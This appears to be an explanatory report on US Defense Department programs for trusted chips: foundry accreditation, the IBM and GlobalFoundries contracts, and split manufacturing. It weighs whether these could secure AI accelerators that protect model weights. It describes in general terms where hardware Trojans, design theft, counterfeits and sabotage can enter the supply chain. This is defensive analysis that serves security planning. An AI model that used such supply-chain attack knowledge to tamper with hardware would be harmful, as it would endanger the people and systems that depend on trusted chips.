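# US government programs for trusted chips, and whether they could supply AI accelerators

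## How a chip is made and where it can be compromised

The US Department of Defense (DoD), also now called the Department of War, depends on chips for missiles, radars, satellites and secure radios, but it makes almost none of those chips. Most come from a commercial industry with its largest plants in Asia, and many companies handle each chip before anyone installs it. Since the early 2000s, the department and the intelligence agencies have tried to get chips they can trust by accrediting factories, dividing the manufacture of a chip between two factories, inspecting finished chips, and paying commercial manufacturers to open advanced production lines to defence customers. People who guard frontier AI systems now have a similar worry about whether they can trust AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models. Whether the government's methods could help them depends on what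 those methods protect, and against whom.

### Three goals and six agencies

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, the public description of DoD's accreditation scheme, lists four duties of a trusted source: keeping an assured chain of custody, preventing tampering, shielding the chip from reverse engineering and from people probing it for weaknesses, and ensuring that supply faces no reasonable threat of disruption. These duties protect the confidentiality of the design, the integrity of the chip, and the continuity of supply.

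A program can meet two of these and miss the third. A foundry employee who sells a copy of a radar chip's layout exposes the design without affecting how the radar works. A chip with a malicious circuit can arrive on schedule with its design still secret. Access to chips can also be put at risk without any tampering. In October 2014 IBM, which had been DoD's only source of trusted leading-edge chips for a decade, announced that it was transferring its chip plants to the foreign-owned company GlobalFoundries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) judged DoD's future access to those technologies uncertain in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015).

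The goals also weigh differently for different buyers. A weapons program often owns a secret design and wants it to stay secret. An AI developer usually buys accelerators that Nvidia or another vendor designed, so plain copying hurts the vendor first, while a tampered chip hurts the developer directly. (A stolen layout does still help an attacker look for weaknesses.)

Six bodies run or pay for most of the work:

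- The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits suppliers and manages the Trusted Foundry program.
- The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), which DoD and the National Security Agency set up in 2004 according to the record of a National Academies workshop, handles the contracts with industry.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, drafts DoD's technical guidance on chip assurance, as NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* sets out.
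- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative military research.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies.
- The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the DoD research office for short, has backed the recent projects with commercial manufacturers.

### One chip, from drawing to delivery

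Suppose a defence contractor wants its own chip for a radar, an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC). Its engineers first describe the circuit's behaviour in a language that looks like computer code. Software translates the description into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, the exact geometry of every layer the factory will print. An insider on the team can copy all of this. An insider or an intruder on the design network can also plant a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuitry. The attacker chooses what the Trojan does. In defining hardware assurance, *DoD Microelectronics* (NSA, 2022) includes effects ranging from degraded reliability and denial of service to complex changes of function.

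Most design teams license some ready-made circuit blocks from other companies. Perez and Pagliarini (2020) warn in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* that these blocks can contain hidden functions that give access to restricted parts of the chip. The design software also comes from outside. Areno (2020) points out in *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, an Intel white paper, that a corrupted tool could add circuitry to a clean design or secretly send the design files to someone else's server. Areno adds that many plug-ins for these tools have no digital signature, so users have no good way to check where they came from.

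The finished layout goes to a mask shop, which makes the patterned plates, called masks, that a lithography machine uses to print each layer onto a silicon wafer. The mask shop may belong to the chip manufacturer or to a separate company. Either way, it holds the complete layout and could copy or alter it.

The next stage is the foundry, a plant that manufactures chips to designs supplied by others. It forms the transistors on a bare wafer, then adds layers of metal wiring, joined by small vertical connections called vias. Engineers call the transistor part the front end of line (FEOL) and the wiring above it the back end of line (BEOL). A foundry that does both can copy the licensed blocks, reverse-engineer the rest of the design, insert a Trojan, or overbuild, which means making extra chips and selling them on the grey market.

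After fabrication, the wafer goes through electrical tests, a saw cuts it into dies, and a packaging house mounts each die in a case with external connections. More tests follow. Companies often send testing and packaging offshore, to firms the designer may know little about. A dishonest packager could replace a good die with a bad one, and a dishonest tester could falsify results to hide an accomplice's earlier tampering.

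Even for an honest tester, trying every input on a component is statistically impossible in most cases, according to Areno. A circuit with only 64 input bits has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take about 585 years. Real chips also store information from earlier inputs, which makes the number of cases far larger. A Trojan that activates only on one rare combination can therefore pass every ordinary functional test.

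Before a chip ships, somebody loads it with cryptographic keys and identity numbers and blows electrical fuses that lock its sensitive features, a step called provisioning. Weak keys or a wrongly set fuse can make a chip insecure even if its circuits are sound. The chip then travels through distributors and shippers to the company that builds it into equipment. Areno lists physical alteration in transit and replacement of firmware (the embedded software a chip needs to run) among the attacks at this point, and both come after the most thorough tests.

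Counterfeits can enter here too. Perez and Pagliarini sort them into seven kinds. Four arise in the aftermarket: recycled parts, remarked parts, defective or out-of-specification parts, and parts with forged papers. The other three, which are overproduced, cloned and tampered parts, originate during design or manufacture. Buying directly from the maker avoids most aftermarket counterfeits but does not protect against the other three kinds.

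Supply can stop at any of these steps. A foundry can change owners or drop an old technology, and a war or an export ban can cut off a plant abroad.

Specialists disagree about which step poses the greatest risk. Perez and Pagliarini place the typical Trojan attack in manufacturing, because the foundry holds the whole layout and can pick out the critical spots. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, ranks the designer as more dangerous. A designer knows the circuit's inner workings and can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, whereas a foundry has to squeeze extra hardware into a finished layout, where an inspector is more likely to notice it. The paper gives a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer a severity score of 10, which falls to 8 without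 the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. These scores are judgments, not measurements, and show only the order of severity. But if that order is roughly right, a program that secures the foundry but not the design tools and licensed blocks leaves the greater threat unaddressed.

### How the Pentagon became a small customer

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres (90 nm, 28 nm, 3 nm) or by a label such as Intel 18A. The number once matched a physical dimension on the chip but is now mostly a name. A smaller number means denser transistors, which provide more computing for the same area and power.

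DoD once had considerable influence over the chip industry. It funded key early inventions and, with NASA, was a major customer when the first integrated circuits went on sale, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Demand from consumer electronics later outgrew DoD's, and by 2015 GAO found that the department's requirements had "very little influence on the commercial market". Commercial manufacturers replace their products quickly and have little reason to maintain old technologies, while DoD wants small numbers of unusual parts, some of them in technologies that nobody else buys any more.

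The economics got worse with each node. A leading-edge plant now costs tens of billions of dollars, and a single development cycle for a consumer chip can cost up to a billion. A phone company that spreads a billion dollars over 100 million phones pays $10 per chip for development. A weapons program would pay $100,000 per chip if it needed 10,000 chips, or $10,000 per chip if it needed 100,000, before any manufacturing costs. The National Academies committee considered an increase from 10,000 units to 100,000 and concluded that it falls short of what modern development needs. Attempts to pool demand across programs have mostly failed. The committee also doubted that free manufacturing would fix the problem, since DoD would still struggle to produce competitive designs at the newest nodes.

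Leading chip firms rarely seek defence work, and some avoid it. Their reasons include small orders, slow procurement, export restrictions and security rules. The US share of world chip manufacturing, by sales value, fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and the leading foundries for high-volume production of advanced chips developed in Taiwan and South Korea.

The committee estimates that DoD would have had to start on an AI supercomputer around 2018 to keep pace with commercial companies. DoD's own security rules would have limited any chips it made for the purpose to 90 nm, which the committee says was the most advanced node the Trusted Foundry program then supported. Commercial AI chips were already several generations ahead. AI work also needs very large numbers of the most advanced chips, most of which come from foreign-owned plants abroad. The trusted programs developed to meet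 nearly the opposite need, for small numbers of many different chips.

### What is inside an AI accelerator

Unlike the radar chip in the example, which was one die in one package, an AI accelerator combines many dies from several manufacturers in a single package. Nvidia's Rubin data-centre GPU is a current example. On a board that Nvidia displayed in 2025, each Rubin package held two compute dies, eight stacks of memory and one or two further dies for input and output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time*. Markings on the parts showed that a plant in Taiwan had packaged them.

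The compute dies do the arithmetic. Each is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts the transistor count at 336 billion. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked to shorten the distance data travels. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of it, or 36 per stack. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, so it has its own factories and supply chain. The separate input-output dies link the GPU to its host processor and to other GPUs.

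All of these sit side by side on a connecting layer, with wiring far finer than a circuit board could hold. Joining dies this way is called advanced packaging, and every leading accelerator needs it. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* reports that Rubin uses CoWoS-L, a packaging technology from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. The firmware, which starts the device and enforces many of its security settings, comes last.

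Each additional component gives an attacker another place to tamper with the chip. NSA warns that subverting a part that only distributes power could be catastrophic, even though the part may be simple and hold nothing secret. It also says that no networked component should get a lower level of assurance than another with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. If the same rule is applied to an accelerator, the memory stacks and input-output dies need the same scrutiny as the compute dies, because all the data the compute dies process passes through them.

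Official guidance does not yet focus on such packages. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) describes two reports on threats to ASICs that NSA published on 25 August 2026. The reports follow a chip from its first requirements to delivery, and the first report sorts possible compromises into 18 categories. They deal mainly with a single die in a package. Multi-chip modules, 3D packaging and firmware fall outside their primary scope, according to Rambus, which sells security circuitry for chips and so has a commercial interest in the gap.

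### Security Level 5, and why the chip matters to it

An AI system protected to Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The term comes from a 2024 RAND Corporation report on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's list of attacks, which Nevo reproduces in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, includes attacks through the equipment an AI company buys.

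Encryption can protect weights on a disk, on a network cable and in the host computer's memory, but a processor needs the unencrypted numbers to do useful arithmetic at speed. In the architecture that Thiergart and colleagues propose, the weights are unencrypted only inside the accelerator. The accelerator also stores secret keys and issues the attestation, a cryptographic proof that it is a genuine device running approved code. A Trojan in that chip would therefore be where the weights are unencrypted, and the attestation would come from the compromised chip.

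A thief would still need to get the weights out. The draft standard cuts the network off from the outside world and physically limits how fast data can leave the enclosure around the weights, so a chip that could read everything might export very little. These measures don't prevent sabotage, because an accelerator can spoil a training run, or fail when the attacker chooses, without sending any data out.

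## The accredited foundry: how the Trusted Foundry program works

The Trusted Foundry program, the oldest of DoD's current methods for judging chips, evaluates the company that makes them. DMEA's inspectors look at who works in a plant, how the plant keeps outsiders away from sensitive work, and how it accounts for designs, wafers and finished parts, but they do not have to look at the chips themselves. A company that passes may produce custom chips for weapons and intelligence systems.

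The name "Trusted Foundry" covers two arrangements. The first is a contract under which DoD pays a single manufacturer to keep its more advanced production open to government customers. IBM held that contract first, and GlobalFoundries holds it now. The second is a list of accredited companies, called trusted suppliers, which range from design houses to test laboratories. These companies get no yearly contract or guaranteed orders. Accreditation only helps them bid for government work (Blessing, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, 2025).

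### What DMEA inspects

DMEA defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing the integrity of the people and processes behind a chip, from design to distribution. According to GAO, accreditation includes security clearances for the site and its personnel. DMEA sponsors these clearances through a cooperative research agreement with the supplier, and uses the same agreement to set security rules tailored to that company.

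The company pays for most of this. It funds the secure infrastructure, the data collection and the staff who run its trusted work, according to the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress. The agreements also benefit DoD by letting DMEA acquire designs and production processes from suppliers. When a supplier drops a product, DMEA can have more of it made on demand, so DoD does not have to buy a lifetime's stock in advance.

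Inspectors also check the chain of custody. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), a National Defense Industrial Association conference briefing, lists the requirements. A supplier must document how it acquired, transferred, handled and disposed of materials and components, keep logs of material and personnel, and maintain line-of-sight monitoring. For a batch of radar-chip wafers, the supplier must record everyone who moves the batch and have someone watch them do it. Disposal matters because a rejected wafer still carries the secret layout.

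DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), the certificate it issued to a unit of the defence contractor BAE Systems, illustrates what accreditation promises. In it, DMEA expresses DoD's confidence that the company can deliver trusted goods and services to US government users. DMEA places the company in Category 1A, which corresponds to Mission Assurance Category 1, DoD's label at the time for the systems whose failure it could least accept. The certificate was valid for two years. DoD's current rules require DMEA to review every accreditation annually.

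Category 1A is the highest accreditation level, according to *SkyWater Technology*, a trade notice about the chipmaker in Defense and Munitions. It can cover both classified and unclassified designs, as it does at the chip plant run by the government-owned Sandia National Laboratories, according to the lab's *Sandia receives DoD ‘trusted foundry’ accreditation*. In 2016, one accredited broker offered a Category 1B process for unclassified work only. A plant may have to go through accreditation again when its ownership changes. SkyWater's Minnesota plant first reached Category 1A in 2010 under an earlier owner, and DMEA accredited it again when SkyWater was formed in 2017.

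### Nine services, accredited one by one

DMEA accredits nine kinds of service, and a company can be accredited for one without the others. Design, mask manufacturing, fabrication, packaging and testing match the steps in the radar-chip example. Mask data parsing converts a layout into instructions for the machine that draws the masks. Post-processing covers work on finished wafers before packaging, such as thinning them. An aggregator combines several customers' designs for one production run, and a broker arranges the whole sequence for a customer who does not want to deal with each company separately.

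The number of facilities accredited by DMEA grew from 62 in July 2014 to 78 by October 2016 and 83 by 6 September 2023. But the number of foundries among them, the plants that can make chips, fell from 17 in 2014 to 16 in 2023. The 2023 figures, from NDIA, count each supplier location separately. Those 83 locations held 193 accredited services between them. DMEA publishes the current list on its website.

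Defence contractors such as Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon have held accreditations, as have universities and the NSA's own microelectronics group. In 2017 the list of accredited suppliers also included sites outside the United States, such as a foundry in Sydney and an IBM packaging plant in Quebec.

An accredited plant does not treat all its work as trusted. Many suppliers run a commercial business alongside the secure one, and GlobalFoundries offers three routes through its factories: commercial, trusted, and one that follows US arms-export rules. Programs therefore have to ask for the trusted route in the contract, as the Department of Defense advised in 2014. Otherwise, even an accredited company may supply a chip that went through the commercial route.

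Every company in the chain also has to be cleared, because a cleared foundry cannot make up for an uncleared mask shop that has already altered the layout.

### How a program orders a chip

An order begins inside the government, where a weapons program's engineers identify the functions essential to the mission and the components that perform them. If one of those components is a custom chip, the program office has to put the requirement for trusted suppliers into its solicitation and statement of work, because DoD's policy applies to DoD organisations and not to their contractors. The contractor then has to pass the same requirement down to its suppliers. It can hire an accredited broker to manage every step, or choose an accredited company for each one.

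Any government-sponsored program can have chips made through TAPO, the office that manages the contract with the main foundry. TAPO has already negotiated the terms, with prices based on the combined demand of all its users. It also holds licences for common circuit blocks so that programs do not have to buy their own. It offers prototypes, low- or high-volume production, a library of standard blocks, and limited packaging and testing.

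TAPO also offers shared wafers, known as multi-project wafers. DARPA's MOSIS service developed the approach in 1981 to cut the cost of experimental chips. Suppose 20 programs each need a chip about 6 millimetres square. All 20 designs fit in the area that a lithography machine prints in one exposure, so the programs can share one set of masks. If the set costs $2 million, each program pays $100,000. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 60 such exposures, so each program gets about 60 chips per wafer. Ten wafers would give it about 600, which may be enough for a radar program.

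The saving depends on small chips and small orders. The compute die in a leading AI accelerator fills almost the whole exposure, so the masks would have no room for other designs. And a buyer who wants hundreds of thousands of chips needs thousands of dedicated wafers, so the masks are a minor part of the total cost.

Shared wafers also create a security risk, because whoever combines the designs sees all of them. This is presumably why DMEA accredits aggregators as a separate service.

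### What DoD requires for custom chips

The program's main legal basis is DoD Instruction 5200.44, first issued in November 2012. It applies to national security systems, to other DoD systems where a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, and to any system that a senior official judges critical to a military or intelligence mission. DoD had to buy integrated circuits for those systems from a DMEA-accredited supplier if the circuits were custom-designed, custom-manufactured or tailored for a specific military use.

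The Department of Defense's February 2024 revision, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), keeps that requirement and adds a formal process for exceptions. When no trusted supplier is available, the head of the relevant DoD component, such as a military department or defence agency, must approve the purchase. Before approving it, the component head must consider a list of risk-management measures, including testing the hardware, planning protections for the system's whole life, and reviewing intelligence on the supplier.

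Exceptions were common long before 2024. Blessing found that DoD had often waived the use of trusted suppliers for financial or schedule reasons, and that many contractors had avoided the requirement that way. The new text gives unavailability as the ground for an exception and does not mention cost or delay. That looks stricter on paper. But unavailability is the normal situation for anyone who needs a chip more advanced than the accredited plants can make, so the exception may cover exactly the chips that matter most for computing power. (A separate instruction from June 2025, the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), deals with evidence-based assurance.)

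Most chips in military equipment fall outside the custom-chip requirement. In 2014 custom chips made up less than 2 percent of the microcircuits that DoD acquired, and the vast majority of off-the-shelf parts were not available from an accredited source. A U.S. Air Force briefing calls custom chips a last resort and says that only the commercial supply chain can meet DoD's needs. Putting an off-the-shelf part in a weapon does not make it a custom chip. By the same logic, the requirement does not force DoD to find an accredited foundry for standard Nvidia accelerators that it buys for a data centre.

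DoD also uses many field-programmable gate arrays, chips that a customer configures after manufacture. They are often a cheaper substitute for a custom chip. In 2014, foreign plants made the commercial arrays DoD relied on, and officials were still studying how to protect those chips.

### From the NSA's own plant to one commercial supplier

Before the intelligence agencies came to depend on commercial foundries, the NSA opened its own chip plant, the Special Processing Laboratory, in 1990. The American manufacturer National Semiconductor ran it. The plant served the defence community through the 1990s, while commercial technology advanced and production moved abroad.

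In an October 2003 memo, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a Defense Trusted Integrated Circuit Strategy. He directed officials to identify plants that could qualify as trusted sources and the products they could make, find near-term ways to keep domestic capability while preserving competition, and develop procedures for testing chips' integrity. He also called for preserving a healthy domestic commercial chip industry. DoD's acquisition chief issued guidance in January 2004 and started a pilot with the NSA, which led to TAPO and the IBM contract.

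According to GAO, IBM was the only company based in the United States that could meet the need for trusted leading-edge chips. Its first contract ran for ten years, and a second ten-year contract began in 2014, though the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) notes that either side could end the relationship each year.

Starting in 2006, DoD expanded accreditation to companies that made older kinds of chips and to design, packaging and test firms. GAO reported that by August 2014 there were 63 trusted suppliers besides IBM, 15 of which could fabricate chips. Industry officials told GAO that they had made minimal use of these suppliers, mainly because the suppliers lacked the technology.

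IBM completed the sale of its chip plants to GlobalFoundries in July 2015. GlobalFoundries' main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government, so the federal committee that screens foreign purchases reviewed the deal. GlobalFoundries set up a US subsidiary to run the two plants, at East Fishkill in New York and Burlington in Vermont, and signed a special security agreement with the US government. TAPO then transferred the rest of IBM's contract to the subsidiary. The US government accepted a foreign state's stake in the owner of DoD's most advanced trusted plants because it had no near-term alternative. GAO had looked at other trusted suppliers, other US-owned plants and foreign foundries, and concluded that none could replace IBM's services soon.

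The next disruption came in August 2018, when GlobalFoundries decided to stop developing new generations of technology and continue making chips at 12 nm and larger. The following year it agreed to sell East Fishkill to another American company, ON Semiconductor. Neither decision had much to do with DoD, whose contract brought in less than 2 percent of GlobalFoundries' revenue by the Potomac Institute's estimate.

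In May 2023 DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' large plant in Malta, New York, as a Category 1A supplier (GlobalFoundries, 2023). The accreditation includes the company's 12 nm process, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). DoD thus gained accredited production at 12 nm almost five years after GlobalFoundries decided not to develop more advanced processes.

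A third ten-year contract followed in September 2023. GlobalFoundries put its value at $3.1 billion, an average of $310 million a year if DoD spends all of it. The full $3.1 billion is a small fraction of what a new leading-edge plant costs. Digitimes reported that the contract gives DoD and its contractors manufacturing at 12 nm and larger, along with prototyping, circuit libraries and early access to technologies in development. For newer nodes, DoD turned to Intel and the Secure Enclave program.

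### Why accounts of the best node differ

In August 2016, accredited plants already had processes including 45 nm and 32 nm, which conflicts with the National Academies committee's figure of 90 nm for the program's best node around 2018. The committee gives no source for its figure.

The two figures may describe different plants. East Fishkill was the more advanced of the two factories IBM sold, while Burlington's technology stopped at around 90 nm. Someone who thought of Burlington as the trusted foundry, particularly after the sale of East Fishkill, would naturally name 90 nm. Or a reader may have mistaken GAO's threshold for leading-edge chips for the program's limit. GAO counted any chip at 90 nm or smaller as leading-edge, a generous threshold in 2015, when the first 90 nm chips were more than ten years old.

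Both explanations are guesses, but 32 nm is the better figure for the years before 2019. The correction does little to weaken the committee's point about AI chips. Commercial AI chips in 2018 used 12 to 16 nm processes, so a chip from the best trusted line would still have been at least two generations behind.

The most advanced process that public records currently support for a plant that itself holds Category 1A accreditation is 12 nm. The actual limit may be a smaller node, because IBM has returned to the program in another role.

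### What IBM's newer accreditation permits

IBM sold its factories but kept a security business. In 2017 it still held accreditations as a broker, designer and tester. DMEA has since accredited it for security services that it adapted to the needs of an advanced chipmaker based in the United States. The announcement, *IBM Receives Trusted Supplier Accreditation from the Department of Defense* (MC Press Online), does not name the chipmaker. In it, DMEA's director, Nicholas Martin, said the accreditation gave DoD access to an additional "advanced ASIC technology node", which he did not identify.

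Under a related 33-month contract called Trusted Foundry Access II, IBM is to keep setting up secure manufacturing routes inside state-of-the-art commercial plants, according to ERP Today's *IBM wins new contract with Department of Defense*. A commercial company owns the plant and makes chips there for ordinary customers, while IBM supplies the security procedures that allow defence chips made in the same plant to qualify as trusted.

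DMEA accredited services that IBM had customised for one manufacturer, which does not allow IBM to declare any factory trusted. The two announcements also leave out what an AI developer would most want to know: how many wafers the secure route can handle, whether it covers packaging, and who checks the engineers who maintain the manufacturer's equipment. Still, the arrangement shows that DMEA does not require a dedicated defence plant, and only a secure route through a large commercial factory could plausibly extend accreditation to the nodes that accelerators use.

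### The case against the program, and its defenders

GAO mainly criticized DoD's dependence on one company. DoD's strategy covered the integrity of chips and the confidentiality of designs but had no plan for losing its only advanced supplier. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had warned DoD in February 2005, when it recommended urgent action and found that the department had "no overall vision of its future microelectronics components needs". When IBM sold its plants ten years later, programs that relied on its technology faced possible delays and redesigns.

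In October 2018 the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank near Washington, warned that DoD was at very high risk of soon losing GlobalFoundries as well. The company had not made a profit since its founding in 2009, and it could leave the contract at any annual renewal. Many of the technologies that DoD bought from it had no other supplier. The institute compared five responses on trust, range of products, long-term viability, speed and cost:

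- invite new bids for the contract;
- build a complete government plant;
- buy GlobalFoundries' trusted plants;
- have a commercial foundry make the transistors and a government plant add the wiring;
- buy commercial parts off the shelf.

It recommended dividing the work between a commercial foundry and a government plant, as it had in 2015.

This warning was only partly right. GlobalFoundries completed its contract and then signed another, so the sudden cut-off never came. But the institute was right that DoD had little influence over the company. GlobalFoundries' decision to stop at 12 nm did lasting damage by leaving DoD without a path to newer technology, even though the company stayed under contract.

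The National Academies committee went further, arguing that the program itself made matters worse. The advanced chip industry uses different plants from the program's, so defence designers lose touch with modern manufacturing and with the circuit blocks other companies develop for it. On this view, security requirements meant to protect DoD's access to good chips have narrowed it.

DMEA and its suppliers defend the program mostly on other grounds. DMEA says the program is cost-effective and that no other arrangement guarantees the government advanced, trusted production in the small quantities it usually needs. Martin calls accreditation a benchmark for assurance. GlobalFoundries cites its strict security and the early access it gives DoD to new technologies. According to NDIA's briefing, accredited suppliers keep making parts after the commercial market has moved on, regardless of order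 size.

These benefits matter to a missile program that needs 500 chips now and the same again 15 years later. But they don't address the complaint about technology, and early access to a company's new processes is less useful once the company has stopped pursuing smaller nodes. The two sides disagree partly because they have different customers in mind. Accreditation works reasonably well for a program office that needs a few thousand radiation-resistant chips at 90 nm, but a customer who needs the densest chips available has to find another source.

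### What accreditation leaves untested

The best argument for vetting manufacturers is that ordinary testing cannot reliably find Trojans, which are flaws deliberately hidden inside a chip, so it makes sense to control who has the chance to plant them. The Department of Defense told Congress in 2014 that conventional methods catch damaged markings and crude counterfeits but miss these hidden flaws. More advanced analysis, which strips a chip layer by layer and images it, can help, but it takes time, skill and expensive equipment.

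Accreditation makes many attacks harder. A foreign agent without a clearance cannot easily get near the wafers, and a thief who swaps a box of dies has to get past logs and watchers. Accreditation protects less well against employees who hold clearances. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames and the FBI agent Robert Hanssen both held them for years while they spied for Moscow. In a chip plant, an engineer with legitimate access to layout files could change one before it reached the mask machine. The custody record would still show only authorised people and no missing wafers, so finding the change would require comparing the file, or the finished chip, with the original design.

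A flaw already in the design is even harder for a foundry to deal with. A foundry's job is to reproduce the layout it receives, so even a trusted one will reproduce any Trojan the layout contains. DMEA also accredits design houses, but a cleared engineer at one can still license an outside circuit block with a hidden function.

Every foundry depends on outside companies for design software and manufacturing equipment, and the nine accredited services do not include making either. According to Blessing, US chipmakers have relied on the Dutch firm ASML for lithography machines since 2001. Accreditation can restrict what a visiting technician or a software update can access inside the plant, but it does not cover the people who built the machine or wrote the code.

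The NSA's August 2026 guidance on custom chips reflects these limits. The agency tells programs to use accredited processes or request a waiver. According to Rambus, it also recommends extra validation for any step in a chip's development or manufacture that accredited suppliers don't carry out. Nearly all complex chips will have such steps.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much protection accreditation provides. Blessing found no public document that sets measurable performance thresholds for trusted chips. A list of cleared suppliers shows that companies met DMEA's criteria on a certain date, but not how likely it is that a determined intelligence service could get a Trojan through one of them. DoD may reasonably accept that uncertainty for a radar chip that has a few thousand copies and a limited set of enemies, but SL5 assumes an attacker that can spend years recruiting or placing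 a single cleared employee.

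## Split manufacturing: dividing a chip between two foundries

Split manufacturing would let DoD use a more advanced foundry than any it has accredited, without having to trust it. The advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted plant with older equipment adds the upper layers. The advanced foundry never receives the layout of the upper wiring, so it has the logic gates but not all the connections that make them work as, for example, a radar processor.

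Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities proposed split manufacturing to DARPA in a white paper in about 2006, according to Perez and Pagliarini. IARPA took it up in 2011 with a research program called Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC). In *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Polla (2011) promised the intelligence agencies the highest performance available from foreign commercial foundries and "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry.

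Split manufacturing works best against theft. A foundry can't sell extra copies of a chip it can't finish, and it can't easily copy a design when it lacks part of the wiring. It also has trouble aiming a Trojan at a particular function if it can't tell which gates perform that function. Untargeted sabotage is still possible, because a foundry can weaken transistors without knowing what they do.

### One wafer, two plants

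The designers of a radar chip start with a process design kit, the rules, component models and software files that a foundry gives its customers. An ordinary kit covers one company's process, so for a split chip engineers have to build a hybrid kit that combines the advanced foundry's transistors and lower wiring with the trusted plant's upper wiring. The design software then lays out the whole chip, and the designers divide the layout into two parts, one for each plant.

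The advanced foundry processes its part first. Polla expected this to take 15 to 25 masks, with another 1 to 8 at the trusted plant. The foundry stops partway through a normally continuous process, protects the unfinished wafers and ships them. The trusted plant then has a much harder job than usual. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) describes preparing and shipping these wafers as the only difference for the supply chain, which may be true of the logistics.

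The trusted plant's machines have to place vias on wires that another company's machines printed. Engineers use electrical, mechanical or optical techniques to line up the two parts. A via that misses its wire leaves a broken connection, and one that strays too far can short-circuit to the neighbouring wire. After adding the remaining layers, the trusted plant sends the wafers to a packaging and testing company, which also has to be trustworthy because it handles complete chips.

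### Where the cut can fall

Engineers number the metal layers upwards from M1, the layer nearest the transistors. Although the split could in principle come after any step, modern copper wiring requires the advanced foundry to finish on a metal layer and the trusted plant to begin with the vias that land on it. In the usual process, called dual damascene, a plant etches the holes for the vias and the trenches for the wires above them, then fills both with metal in one operation. The vias between M1 and M2 therefore have to come from the same plant as M2.

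Those vias have to fit. Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues (2014), in *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication*, proposed a compatibility rule that Perez and Pagliarini give in this form:

minimum wire width ≥ minimum via width + 2 × minimum enclosure

The wire width is that of the advanced foundry's top metal layer, while the via width and enclosure are those of the trusted plant. Enclosure is the margin of metal that must surround the via on each side to allow for small alignment errors.

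If the trusted plant's smallest via is 100 nm wide and needs 20 nm of metal on either side, the wire beneath it must be at least 100 + 2 × 20 = 140 nm wide. A 70 nm wire is too narrow. Designers can sometimes draw a wider landing pad where the via comes down, but each pad leaves less space for other wires.

Perez and Pagliarini warn that this rule is no longer sufficient for modern processes, which have separate requirements for the ends of wires and for vias with metal on one, two or three sides. A single shared legal via shape would make two processes compatible in theory, but a practical design needs a selection of shapes for signals and power so that the software can route the chip efficiently.

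The choice of layer also determines what equipment the trusted plant needs. Wires get wider and farther apart in higher layers, as *Concerted Wire Lifting* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2021) shows for a ten-layer 45 nm process. Pitch is the distance from one wire to the same point on the next, and the last column below assumes that a wire takes up half its pitch.

| Last layer from the advanced foundry | Layers left for the trusted plant | Finest pitch the trusted plant must print | Approximate width of wires below the cut |
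|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9 | 140 nm | 65 nm |
| M3 | 7 | 280 nm | 70 nm |
| M6 | 4 | 800 nm | 140 nm |
| M8 | 2 | 1,600 nm | 400 nm |

Patnaik and colleagues recommend cutting just below a jump in pitch, so that the trusted plant prints only the coarser wires. A cut after M3 would follow that advice, but the trusted plant in the example could not land its 100 nm vias on the 70 nm wires without wider pads. A cut after M6 would barely meet the rule.

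A low cut is better for security because design software places connected gates close together and completes most connections in the lower layers. A cut after M6 or M8 therefore hides relatively few connections, and researchers dispute how many of those a foundry could work out anyway. TIC aimed for a cut after the first or second metal layer. But Polla acknowledged in a briefing that the lowest wiring layers require the same manufacturing capability as the transistors, which undermines the plan to finish the chip in an older plant.

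A low cut also splits ready-made circuit blocks. The standard cells that make up ordinary logic typically use two metal layers, and memory blocks use four or five. If the cut passes through a block, someone has to redesign that block for the hybrid process. If the vendor supplied only an outline and left the foundry to insert the real layout, the customer doesn't have the geometry to divide.

Older equipment can also be expensive. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022) uses two GlobalFoundries plants to illustrate the cost of finishing a 45 nm chip. A 110 nm plant suitable for a cut after M3 required $1.4 billion of investment, and a 350 nm plant suitable for a cut after M6 required $1.3 billion. On those figures, a government building a new plant would save about 7 percent by choosing the later cut, but would give up a good deal of secrecy. The economics look better if a suitable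 trusted plant already exists.

### Testing gates that have no connections

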